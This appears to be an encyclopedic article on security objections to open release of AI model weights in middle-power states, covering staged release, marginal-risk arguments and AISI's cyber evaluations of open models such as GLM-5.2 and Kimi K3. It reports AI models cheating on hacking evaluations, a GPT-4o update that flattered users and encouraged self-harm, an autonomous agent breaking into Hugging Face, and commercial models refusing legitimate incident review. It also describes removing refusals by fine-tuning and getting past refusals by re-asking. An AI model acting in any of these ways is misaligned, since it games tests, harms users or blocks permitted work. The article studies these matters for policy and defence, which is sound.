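# Security and safety objections to unrestricted open release of AI models in middle-power states

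## Open-weight models, middle powers and the officials who object

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. The developer of a closed-weight model keeps the weights and gives others access only through a service it controls. Anthropic's Claude models are closed, while DeepSeek's R1 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, both from Chinese companies, are open. Many governments outside the United States and China favour open-weight models, which are cheap and which no foreign supplier can switch off. In the same states, people who deal with threats from hackers, spies, weapons and disease have warned about unrestricted open release, in which a developer publishes the weights of a highly capable model without staged access, vetting of users or a safety condition the model must meet first.

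### Weights and what a download allows

A model's weights are the numbers, billions of them in a large model, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Developers set them through training, which costs hundreds of millions of dollars for a leading model, according to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), written with advice from nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations. When the weights are released openly, anyone can download the trained model without paying for that training.

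A person with a copy can run the model on their own machines, so medical records or legal files stay on site. They can examine its internal workings, which much safety research requires. They can also fine-tune it, meaning train it further on their own examples, to work in a minority language or draft contracts, and then share the altered version. They can do all of this without the developer knowing.

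The same freedoms let users remove the safeguards by which developers try to stop harmful use. A company with a closed model can filter requests and answers, watch for abuse and ban accounts. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), which has four co-authors from the UK's AI Security Institute, points out that anyone who downloads a model can simply disable any filter that comes with the weights. Fine-tuning can undo the refusals trained into the model itself, and nobody can recall copies once they have been downloaded.

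A few open-weight models fit on a personal device, but the largest need specialised machines. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that the risk of the largest models being misused comes mainly from well-resourced actors, because serving and fine-tuning them takes computing power and expertise. Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, produced the framework with Z.AI, which develops open-weight models and so has a stake in the conclusion. The point is still fair, though a group that can afford to rent the machines does not have to own them.

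Politicians and journalists often call all open AI releases "open source". *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) explains that open-source software comes with its code and a permissive licence, while most "open" AI releases leave out the training data and training code. The paper also gives a reason why the weights matter more than the licence: Meta's terms prohibited military use of its open-weight models, but Chinese military users allegedly used them anyway.

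### From internal use to full publication

Developers have more than two options for releasing a model. The levels and examples below follow Bengio and colleagues. An API (third row) is an interface that lets other people's software send requests to a model.

| Level of access | What an outsider can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | Nothing | Google's Flamingo |
| Hosted access | Use the model inside one app or website | Midjourney v7 |
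| API | Build the model into other software | Anthropic's Claude 4 |
| API with fine-tuning | Adapt the model without holding its weights | OpenAI's GPT-5 |
| Downloadable weights | Run and alter the model anywhere | Meta's Llama 4, DeepSeek's R1 |
| Weights, training data and code | Study how the model came about as well | BigScience's BLOOM, under a licence that restricts some uses |

For security, the important division in the table is between the fourth and fifth rows. Above it, the developer can still cut off someone's access. A developer can move down the table at any time but can never move back up across that division, which is the argument for staged release. *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, a 2025 post from the AI Security Institute, describes staged release as giving access step by step, watching how people use the model at each step, and only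 then publishing the weights. The early steps can be open to everybody or only to users whose identity the developer has checked. Outside auditors can have full access before anyone else does.

Offering a model as a service before publishing its weights does not by itself make a release staged in this sense. Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3 on 17 July 2026, first as a service on its own computers, and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. Krywko (2026), in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, describes a commercial reason for publishing them. Demand had swamped the company's computing capacity within three days, and published weights would let other firms host the model. Ten days is not long to look for misuse, and looking helps only if the developer is prepared to withhold the weights.

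### Which states, and why they lean towards open weights

A middle power, here, is a state with real diplomatic, economic or technical weight that is neither the United States nor China, though there is no agreed list. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) deals mainly with Europe, Japan and South Korea, while in Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) Liz Kendall, then Britain's technology secretary, named France, Germany and Canada as partners; Australia, India and Singapore also fit the definition. None of them can match American or Chinese spending on the largest models, but open weights give their governments access to capable models at lower cost, with more control and less dependence on US suppliers. Analysts at ORF Middle East, a think tank, judge Chinese open-weight models good enough for most business work at a fraction of the price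 of American closed ones. A ministry can also keep its data on its own premises and adapt the model to its own language and law, and universities that could never train such a model can study its internal workings. The risk of depending on US suppliers became concrete in June 2026, when a US export-control directive required Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The company could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until the US government lifted the controls. Brookings therefore suggests keeping open-weight models as a fallback. Ukraine had already built its national language model on Google's open-weight Gemma, and its acting digital minister, Oleksandr Bornyakov, explained the choice in the foreword to the Tony Blair Institute's *Open Source* (2026): "sovereignty means owning the adaptation layer, not paying for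 a black box". *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, a survey of government-backed model projects, found that they overwhelmingly release their weights too, including Italy's Minerva, Germany's SOOFI and India's BharatGen.

Most of the strongest open-weight models in 2026 are Chinese. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) listed GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8 in September. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reported that on 3 December Kimi K3.1 Pro led all open-weight models with a score of 337 on an index that combines many tests. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323, and the best publicly available closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. Users choose models for their quality and price, and the Tony Blair Institute put Chinese models at 50 to 60 per cent of new open-model adoption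 in early 2026, against 25 to 30 per cent for American ones.

A government that chooses open weights to depend less on the United States may well end up using a Chinese model. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) includes hedging, by using AI from several countries, among its four strategies, but cautions that relying on DeepSeek's or Meta's open models may still be a form of dependence. This dependence is weaker than with a subscription, because the supplier can withhold the next version but the copy already on the government's servers keeps working. Officials who worry about dangerous capabilities face a more awkward problem. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the UK Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, notes that firms headquartered in the United States and China develop most of the most advanced models, open and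 closed, and that UK law does not reach them.

### The four groups

Safety institutes are state bodies that test advanced AI models. Britain founded the first in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025; AISI is the short form of both names. It has about 100 staff and £360 million in government funding. A reporter for The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) watched four of its experts bombard a chatbot with automated prompts until it produced a recipe for anthrax. The institute is now part of the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister. Older descriptions place it in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which the government broke up in 2026. On 29 November 2026 the AI Security Institute (2026) wrote directly to the prime minister, Andy Burnham,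 whose office published the letter a day later.

AISI has no regulatory power. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) stress in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that it sees closed models before release because companies let it. They count ten other countries with a similar body, including France and Japan. Once a developer has published a model's weights, AISI can download them and test the model as thoroughly as it likes, but the tests can no longer affect the decision to publish.

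Cybersecurity and intelligence agencies are older and, in some cases, have legal powers of their own. In Britain the National Cyber Security Centre, which advises government, business and the public on defending their networks, is part of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. GCHQ answers to the foreign secretary, while MI5, the domestic security service, answers to the home secretary. Much of what these agencies know is secret, which makes their warnings harder for outsiders to weigh than AISI's published tests. The agencies also have closer ties to AISI than their formal structure suggests. Adam Beaumont, AISI's interim director in May 2026, used to be a top AI officer at GCHQ, and the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) appeared in October under the names of both AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre.

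Defence bodies are the defence ministries, the armed forces and their laboratories. SecurityInformed reported that Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the Ministry of Defence's science organisation, would join AISI in assessing what frontier AI (the most capable current models) could do to the country's security. Defence bodies are customers for AI models as well as critics of their open release. Bornyakov argues for openness partly on military grounds, saying that a state that uses AI in its defence needs to be able to see inside it.

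Biosecurity advisers are the loosest group. They work on preventing outbreaks, natural or deliberate, and ask whether an AI model could help somebody make or spread a pathogen. Some are government scientists who report through their own departments. Others work at research organisations, such as the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London or RAND, which answer to their own boards and can influence policy only by persuasion. Even so, both organisations reviewed the *International AI Safety Report*, and Richard Moulange of the Centre was one of its writers.

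### Four positions

An official who "warns about open AI" in a headline may hold any of four positions, and they do not imply one another.

Few official bodies in the middle powers hold that developers should keep the weights of capable models private regardless of test results. Some of the harshest language against open release comes from American industry. Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, argued in July 2026 that a world dominated by open-weight models could end in "full AI communism".

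In its 2025 post, AISI called open-weight systems "the lifeblood of open research and innovation in AI" and credited them with more transparency, wider testing and less concentrated markets. The same post lists eleven techniques developers can use to manage risk, the last of which is "Not deploying high-risk systems with open weights". Either quotation alone would misrepresent AISI's position. The institute thought withholding high-risk systems could be a strong defence, but its researchers picked out two other techniques as the most important: removing dangerous material from the training data, and an audit in which testers with full access to the model first try to retrain it for harm and then measure what it can do.

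That puts AISI closest to the second position, asking for conditions before release. Its advice to developers, which it cannot enforce, dates from when the best open models were much weaker than Kimi K3.1 Pro. Others want the conditions in law. The Commons committee lists ten gaps in Britain's arrangements, including insufficient safeguards for irreversible release, no safety evidence before release and no power to halt deployment. Özcan and colleagues want developers to open a model only if there is credible evidence that they can mitigate its risks.

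How far asking for conditions on release differs from opposing it depends on the standard of proof. AISI conceded in 2025 that no existing method could offer a hard guarantee of safety for open weights. A rule requiring such a guarantee would stop every release it covered, while a rule based only on marginal risk, the danger a model adds to that already posed by existing models and tools, could allow most of them. Anyone who says they only want conditions should therefore be asked which standard of proof they mean.

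The third position is a warning to users about a product. A ministry that tells its staff to keep DeepSeek's app off their phones may be worried about where their data go, or about political slant in the answers. Neither worry is a reason against publishing weights. A downloaded model running on a machine with no outside connection sends DeepSeek no data. AISI, by contrast, takes its results to the developer when its testers break a model's safeguards, and the developer tries to fix the safeguards.

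General warnings about AI threats are the statements most often mistaken for objections to open release. On 15 April 2026 two ministers told business leaders in *AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026) that new models could do hacking work that used to require rare expertise. The model in the news that month was Anthropic's Mythos, which AISI had just tested. Anthropic had declined to give the public access to the model, let alone publish its weights. Sir Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, spoke in October of rogue actors' interest in AI for reconnaissance, attack methods and biological weapons. The Commons committee cites McCallum in one paragraph and discusses Chinese open-weight models in the next, so a hurried reader could easily attribute both points to MI5.

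General warnings of this kind are relevant to open release only if open models will soon be able to do what closed models can do now. The AI Security Institute estimates that open models trail closed ones by four to seven months in hacking.

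## Why published weights are treated as a separate security problem

If an open-weight model matches the closed model of half a year earlier, the same skill at breaking into networks is available both through a company's service and in a file that anyone can download. The security case against unrestricted open release is that the file is more dangerous than the service, even if the two models are equally capable.

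### What a developer gives up

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then one of its main chatbot models. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and the company restored the old version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released later that year and that people were downloading more than three million times a month. If testers had found the same fault in that model, OpenAI could only have published a corrected version and hoped that people switched.

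Withdrawal is one of several powers that a developer loses on publication.

| Power | While the model is a service | After publication |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | The developer can look for patterns of abuse | It sees nothing of what people do on their own machines |
| Filtering | Filters run on the developer's computers | Users can switch off any filter that comes with the model |
| Banning | The developer can close an account | A banned user still has the file |
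| Repair | One update reaches everybody | Each user decides whether to install it |
| Withdrawal | The developer can shut the model down | Existing copies keep working |

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) lists five properties that set open models apart: developers cannot monitor their use, developers cannot recall them, access is wider, customisation is easier, and users can run them locally. The paper traces both the benefits and the risks of openness to these properties, which makes it hard to remove the risks and keep the benefits.

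Some control remains after the weights are published. Companies that host open models for paying customers know which models they are running, and a developer can ask them to watch for abuse. Download sites can remove a model, which Bengio and colleagues consider a real barrier to casual abusers. The AI Security Institute adds that a developer can release a safer replacement, which would make the harmful version obsolete sooner. But none of these measures affects a determined person who already has a copy, and people can pass copies on directly.

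Trained refusals still deter people who lack the skill or patience to remove them, but AISI describes removal as quick and cheap. Tse and colleagues point out that once one person removes a model's refusals and shares the result, many others can use it. Casper and colleagues report that thousands of such altered text models already exist, and that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse images. This use of image generators is the clearest evidence that people misuse shared, modified models in practice, although making images takes far less capability than the attacks that most worry security agencies.

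Bengio and colleagues found that attackers still get past the safeguards on closed models at a high rate, and a thief who stole the weights would have everything an open release provides. They knew of no publicly confirmed theft as of December 2025. Keeping weights closed therefore gives a developer imperfect control, compared with almost none after an open release. A company that has kept its weights closed can respond when it spots a new way around its safeguards, which matters a good deal when attackers' methods keep changing.

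A developer cannot correct a bad release of model weights, so safety depends almost entirely on the tests it runs beforehand. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, doubts that current tests are adequate, citing evidence that David Krueger, a machine-learning professor, gave to Canada's House of Commons in February 2026. Krueger said that tests can reveal that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe." That same month, Anthropic acknowledged that it could not confidently rule out its Claude Opus 4.6 helping moderately resourced state programmes to develop weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic could continue to monitor how people used the model, but a developer with the same doubt about an open model has to resolve it before publication or accept the risk.

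The tests also become less reliable over time. Bengio and colleagues note that a growing share of AI progress comes from techniques that developers apply after initial training. Anyone who has the weights can apply next year's techniques to this year's model, so a test result shows only what the model could do with the methods its testers had.

### Dangerous compared with what?

The main objection to this argument is that irreversibility matters only if the release adds risk. An open model may explain accurately how a pathogen causes a pandemic, but so do textbooks and websites. Kapoor and colleagues therefore argue for measuring marginal risk, meaning the risk a release adds beyond that from existing sources.

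Kapoor and colleagues' framework has six steps. The analyst names a threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources, then establishes how much of that harm already happens and what defences exist. The analyst then presents evidence that open models make the harm worse, estimates how easily defenders could respond, and states the assumptions and uncertainties. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six of them incomplete. They judged those six insufficient on their own to show that open models had added to the risk, but did not call them wrong.

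The framework does not always favour release. Kapoor and colleagues applied it to two cases. They judged the marginal risk low for software that automatically searches for security flaws, because attackers had used such tools for years, defenders could use them too, and there was no known case of criminals succeeding with an open model. They judged it considerable for sexual images made of real people without their consent. Photoshop had long allowed such forgeries, but an open model adapted to a particular victim let people with no skill produce them, and many of the models ran on an ordinary laptop or phone.

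The conclusion about cyber risk dates from February 2024 and no longer holds up well. It rested on stated assumptions, including that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that improving models would not tip the balance towards attackers. AISI's later measurements of hacking ability are a reason to repeat the analysis, as its designers intended. They also warned against basing a release decision on the analysis alone, since it does not weigh benefits against risks or cover dangers that nobody has thought of.

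### How small increases add up

Bengio and colleagues accept marginal risk as one way to assess a release, but argue that acceptable increases can compound into a large one. If ten releases each added 2% to the risk left by the one before, the total risk would rise by about 22%. A regulator who permits any release that raises risk by less than 5% would approve all ten.

| Release | Rise over the previous release | Rise over the starting point |
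|---|---|---|
| First | 2% | 2.0% |
| Third | 2% | 6.1% |
| Fifth | 2% | 10.4% |
| Tenth | 2% | 21.9% |

With the same models and the same limit, the result depends only on the baseline. A regulator who compares each model with its predecessor passes all ten, and would keep passing new ones even after the risk had doubled, at about the thirty-fifth. A regulator who compares each model with the starting point stops at the third.

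Percentages can also mislead because they leave out the starting point. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating the increase in absolute terms, because 5% more deaths from heart attacks is far worse than 5% more deaths from sharks. If the example started from 1,000 serious cyberattacks a year, the ten releases would add 219 a year. If it started from one engineered epidemic a century, they would raise the rate to one every 82 years, and whether that was tolerable would depend on how many people each epidemic killed.

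Some AI developers do use moving baselines. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) reviewed the safety policies of thirteen developers and found at least six that referred, openly or by implication, to risk relative to competitors' models. Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies allowed them to relax their own safeguards if a rival released a similarly capable model with weaker ones. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading its regulator to accept lower safety standards because a competitor had killed more passengers. Microsoft's policy included open-weight models in its comparison, so one careless open release could loosen the rules for closed models as well.

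How risky an open release looks can depend heavily on what the model is compared with, as a test OpenAI ran before releasing gpt-oss shows. By Zhang's account, the model scored 1.2 percentage points below o3, OpenAI's leading closed model, on practical troubleshooting in biology, and the best models came within five points of an estimate for human experts. That looks alarming compared with the expert estimate, but open models that DeepSeek and Moonshot AI had already published did about as well, so the release appears to add very little to what was already available.

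Several writers want the baseline for judging new releases to stay fixed. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls it a "slippery slope" to judge an open release against the developer's previous one. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that most mature safety-critical industries judge their systems against a stable baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* more modestly advises developers to state whether they are comparing against a world before modern AI, and to be ready to reduce total risk by the time it becomes unacceptable.

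However, a fixed baseline does not show whether blocking a particular model would make anyone safer. If nine models with some dangerous skill are already public, blocking a tenth that adds nothing new will not help, however much the total has risen since 2023. The compounding argument also assumes that each release adds something, by being more capable, cheaper or easier to run. A government needs a moving baseline to judge whether a particular model should be published, and a fixed one to judge whether releases together have outgrown society's defences. Even when it can do nothing about a given release, it can respond to the second judgement by paying for better defences.

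### What open weights are good for

Supporters of open release can also point to its security benefits. A security team that hosts a model privately can protect its data and keep working when a commercial model refuses to help. In July 2026 Hugging Face, which runs the main site for sharing open models, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into parts of its systems. Its staff had to review more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker. They first tried leading commercial models, which refused because they mistook the real attack commands in the logs for an attempt at hacking. The staff finished the review with GLM 5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, on their own machines.

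*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) reports that OpenAI's investigation traced the break-in mainly to one of the company's own internal research models, which it had been testing with reduced safeguards. That model's weights had not been published, and an open model helped with the cleanup. This was a single incident with no controlled comparison, and Commey does not conclude that open release would have prevented it. Hugging Face recommended that companies keep the safeguards on hosted models and that defenders have a vetted open model ready as a fallback.

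Outsiders can check an open model against its developer's claims and attack it with the tools a real adversary would use. DeepSeek's R1 gave independent researchers a model near the frontier for safety research that needs the weights. Kapoor and colleagues add that developers of closed models regularly retire old ones, after which nobody can repeat experiments that used them. To find out how a model acquired a bias, however, researchers also need the training data, which most developers keep private.

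Open weights also let small firms compete without training their own models, and they give more people the power to decide what a model may output. Kapoor and colleagues expect greater variety among models to mean fewer failures that affect everyone at once, but they doubt that open release will reduce the power of the few companies that supply chips and computing power. That variety may not appear. Tse and colleagues warn that if most applications are built on a handful of open models, a flaw in one of them spreads to every model derived from it, and no one can push out a fix.

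Not all of these benefits need unrestricted publication. Auditors and safety researchers could do much of their work with supervised access to the weights, if developers could be trusted to give their critics access. Independence from a supplier, the benefit many governments want most, is much harder to provide through supervised access.

### What the security argument needs

The case against publishing a given model holds only if the model has a dangerous capability, the people who would misuse it have no other way to get that capability, and defences will not adapt in time. Most open models lack such a capability. Bengio and colleagues allow that when a model is too weak to be dangerous, the benefits of openness may outweigh the added risk, depending on how much risk the decision-maker will accept. For stronger models, the relevant test is the audit AISI favours, which includes retraining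 the model for harm.

Commey models how much publication adds for a group that might get the same capability another way. If the group finds substitutes for a withheld model at an average rate of *λ* a year, by stealing the weights, building its own model or using a foreign one, its chance of still having none after *t* years is e^(−*λt*). Publication adds that fraction of the capability's value. Commey's illustrative rates are 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for ordinary defenders. After one year, publication would give the attackers 39% of the value, because they would probably have found a substitute anyway, and the defenders 50%. Amateurs with no other route would gain all of it.

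On those numbers, withholding a model does least against hostile states and most against amateurs. But amateurs are also the least able to run the largest models. Moonshot AI recommends at least 64 specialised chips for Kimi K3. Officials must therefore be worried about groups that can use a published model but could not have got an equivalent, such as a criminal gang that can afford to rent machines but has no means of stealing weights. Nobody has measured how many such groups there are. When Commey ran a fuller model through 2,048 combinations of assumptions, open weights with safeguards switched on by default came out best in 44% of them and controlled access in 18%, though a wider range of assumptions raised the share for controlled access to 32%. These percentages are shares of the combinations tested, not the probability that a policy is best. Controlled access did best where casual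 misuse was severe and sophisticated attackers were slow to find substitutes.

Defences are the hardest part to predict. Zhang cites an early poll of experts suggesting that hacking favours attackers, at least in the short term, since an attacker needs only one of the many openings a defender must close. Delaying release helps only if defenders use the time, and a flaw found by an AI model remains open until somebody installs the fix. Commey gives an example in which chosen defenders receive a model a year before the public. If they take two years on average to protect their systems, and attackers take three months on average to find a substitute for the model, the head start succeeds about 11% of the time. Extending it would hardly help, because even with no deadline the defenders would finish first only one time in nine.

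## Measuring how far open models trail closed ones in cyber attack

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, was the institute's first public estimate of how far open models trail closed ones in hacking. The two open-weight models it covers, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, did about as well as closed models that were four to seven months older. AISI's internal tests had found a lag of six to ten months for open models from the first nine months of 2025.

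### Seventy short tasks and a simulated company

Most of the evidence comes from 70 short tasks, each testing a particular skill, such as attacking a web application, breaking weak cryptography or working out what a program does from its compiled code. AISI grades the tasks by the experience a person would need to solve them.

| Level | Experience needed | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | A technical background but little knowledge of security | 18 |
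| Apprentice | About 1 to 3 years in cybersecurity | 25 |
| Practitioner | 3 to 10 years | 19 |
| Expert | More than 10 years | 8 |

Each model had five attempts at every task. Each attempt was limited to 2.5 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, which capped how long the model could work. AISI used these 70 of its 96 tasks because it had also given them to older models. When it ran all 96 with 50 million tokens per task, each open model still matched the same closed ones. Only eight of the 70 tasks are at expert level, so the comparison provides the least evidence about the most worrying attacks.

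AISI uses cyber ranges, simulated networks with vulnerabilities built in, to test whether a model can carry out an attack from start to finish, which short tasks do not show. One range, "The Last Ones", imitates a company with about 20 machines on four connected networks. The attacker starts with access to the network and has 32 steps to complete, which AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model made ten runs of up to 100 million tokens.

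### Turning scores into months

AISI measures the lag in months by finding the earlier closed model whose performance an open model matches and counting the time between their release dates. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex at all four levels. Both closed models were four months older. V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

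On the range, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. Overall it got about as far as Opus 4.5, from November 2025, a lag of just under seven months. V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which is seven months older and was below the frontier in hacking. V4-Pro's lag on the range must therefore be longer than the headline figure of four to seven months.

AISI treats the range results as weaker evidence because it has few ranges. A stalled run is also hard to interpret, since the model may lack a hacking skill or may have lost track of a long plan. The finding that the gap is narrowing also rests on only a few models, and the estimates for 2025 and 2026 overlap. But the four-month figure for GLM-5.2 has independent support. In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), AISI's American counterpart, used different tests and also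 found the model's hacking ability similar to that of Opus 4.6.

The open models were also cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, a 100-million-token run on the range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. On short tasks that both models in a pair always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task against $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 against $0.28 for V4-Pro. AISI ran the open models through other providers, so actual costs may vary. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus, but the extra attempts would help only with steps that V4-Pro sometimes completes.

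AISI's ranges are easier to attack than a well-run network because they have no defenders watching, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off an alarm. But AISI also made little effort to draw out the open models' full ability, and thinks it slightly underestimated them as a result. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) reports that two weeks of such work, on the tools and instructions around one leading model, raised its success rate on a set of hacking tasks by nearly ten percentage points. The improved set-up also needed only about 13% as many tokens to reach a 25% success rate.

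Cheating can also make scores too high. In July 2026 AISI reported that models had cheated in all of its evaluations of hacking ability. The security company Irregular found similar cheating by GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2 (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*). The July study covers only hacking, and AISI says it should not be used to infer how far open models trail in other fields.

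### The joint test of Kimi K3

Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 appeared too late for that study. UK AISI and CAISI tested it together and published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* on 23 July 2026, four days before Moonshot's deadline for publishing the weights.

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built one of the tests, ExploitBench, from 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the software that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser. The model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and has to build the most powerful attack it can. Its score is the percentage it achieves of 16 capabilities, which range from reaching the faulty code to making the target run any code the attacker chooses. Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, GLM-5.2 scored 24.4% and the leading US models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models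 by a wide margin*. Kimi K3 did not achieve the most serious outcome, full execution of the attacker's code, on any of the 41 vulnerabilities, while the leading US models achieved it on an average of 20.

On The Last Ones, a 32-step cyber range, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and the leading US models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the range in one of its ten runs, while the most capable closed models completed it in six or seven out of ten. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone told it to and gave it initial access.

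Kimi K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting any of this. The testers switched off the safeguards surrounding the US models to measure their full ability, but the versions on public sale keep them on. The gap in scores therefore reflects a difference in capability, and it may overstate the difference in what a criminal could get, because anyone can use Kimi K3 as tested, while ordinary customers cannot use the US models without these safeguards.

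The other open models also refused inconsistently. GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 openly malicious requests CAISI gave it, but none of ten tasks that involved building an attack without saying what the attack was for. V4-Pro occasionally refused one of AISI's short tasks, and the testers got round this by asking again.

The institutes called their assessment preliminary. The way Moonshot hosted the model limited which tests they could run, and Kimi K3's overall rating for hacking came from ExploitBench alone. But Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* is consistent with their findings. Irregular found Kimi K3 substantially more reliable over long attacks than GLM-5.2, which had solved nothing in one set of challenges. But Kimi K3 had no verified successes on a harder set.

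### A short lag and a large gap

Open models can be only a few months behind closed ones and still score less than half as much when closed models are improving quickly. On a graph of scores against release dates, the lag is the horizontal distance from an open model back to the closed model it matches, and the gap in scores is the vertical distance up to the best closed model at the time. A five-month lag means a gap of ten points if closed models are gaining two points a month, and fifty points if they are gaining ten points a month.

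Closed models' hacking ability began improving much faster in April 2026. AISI counts the gains from Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, both from that month, among the largest since it began testing. The results on The Last Ones show this change. The figures for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview are AISI's from April, as reported in Blockport's *Claude Mythos completes simulated attack, solves 73% of CTFs*.

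| Model | Date | Average step reached, out of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 (closed) | February 2026 | 16 |
| Mythos Preview (closed) | April 2026 | 22 |
| GLM-5.2 (open) | June 2026 | 11 |
| Kimi K3 (open) | July 2026 | 17 |
| Leading US models (closed) | As of July 2026 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 got slightly further than Opus 4.6, so AISI's method would put it about five months behind. Over those five months the best closed models had moved from step 16 to step 28.5. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 follow the same pattern: it was level with February's Opus 4.6 overall, yet scored 21.4% on ExploitBench against 57.2% for Mythos Preview. (GLM-5.2's score was three points higher in the joint test a fortnight later, so small differences on ExploitBench mean little.)

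This kind of lag measures how long open developers took to reach the pre-jump level of February 2026. AISI says it does not predict whether they will reproduce the jump. By late July, no open model had matched Mythos Preview's average on the range, so the lag for that level was already about three months and still growing.

### Estimates before and since

AISI had published on the gap once before, in its Trends Report of December 2025, whose chapter on open models covers general ability and relies on other organisations' data. Open models trailed closed ones by about four months on an index of eight tests of mathematics, coding, reasoning and languages from the company Artificial Analysis. They trailed by up to eight months on tests by the non-profit METR, which measure how long a task a model can complete. AISI suggested that the two gaps might differ because developers behind the frontier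 tune their models to well-known tests, or because open models struggle more with long tasks. Either explanation fits GLM-5.2's results in 2026, when it trailed by four months on short hacking tasks and nearly seven on the cyber range.

The report also found that the gap in general ability had narrowed for a year and a half up to January 2025, after which the trend depended on the test. According to more recent figures from the research group Epoch AI, the gap has averaged four months since January 2026.

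Sources disagree on whether open models have caught up with the April jump. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026 and held back the weights for two weeks because of its hacking ability, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, wrote that models as capable as Mythos Preview "have now arrived", five months after Anthropic announced it. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, places GLM-5.3 on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability where closed models stood six to seven months earlier, at the beginning of 2026 and before Mythos Preview. Both assessments could be right if GLM-5.3 can build the same kind of attack as Mythos Preview but succeeds less often.

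AISI's list of posts up to 26 October 2026 contains no comparison of open and closed models in hacking after the Kimi K3 assessment. It has continued to measure closed models. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) describes its hardest range so far, which has stronger security than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted route for an attacker. With their safeguards disabled, the two OpenAI models in the title solved Zero Energy in every run they completed, while the company's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6 Astra also scored 100% on ExploitBench, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, so that test can no longer measure how far ahead the best closed models are. GPT-6 Astra came out in September, so if the lag of four to seven months held, an open model would match it between January and April 2027, though this is a guess after such a large jump in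 capability.

### Whether defenders can use the time

AISI describes the lag as preparation time, when defenders with access to the best closed models can act before similar abilities become available without the same safeguards. For this to work, the right defenders must have access, attackers must not, and fixes must reach the affected systems within a few months.

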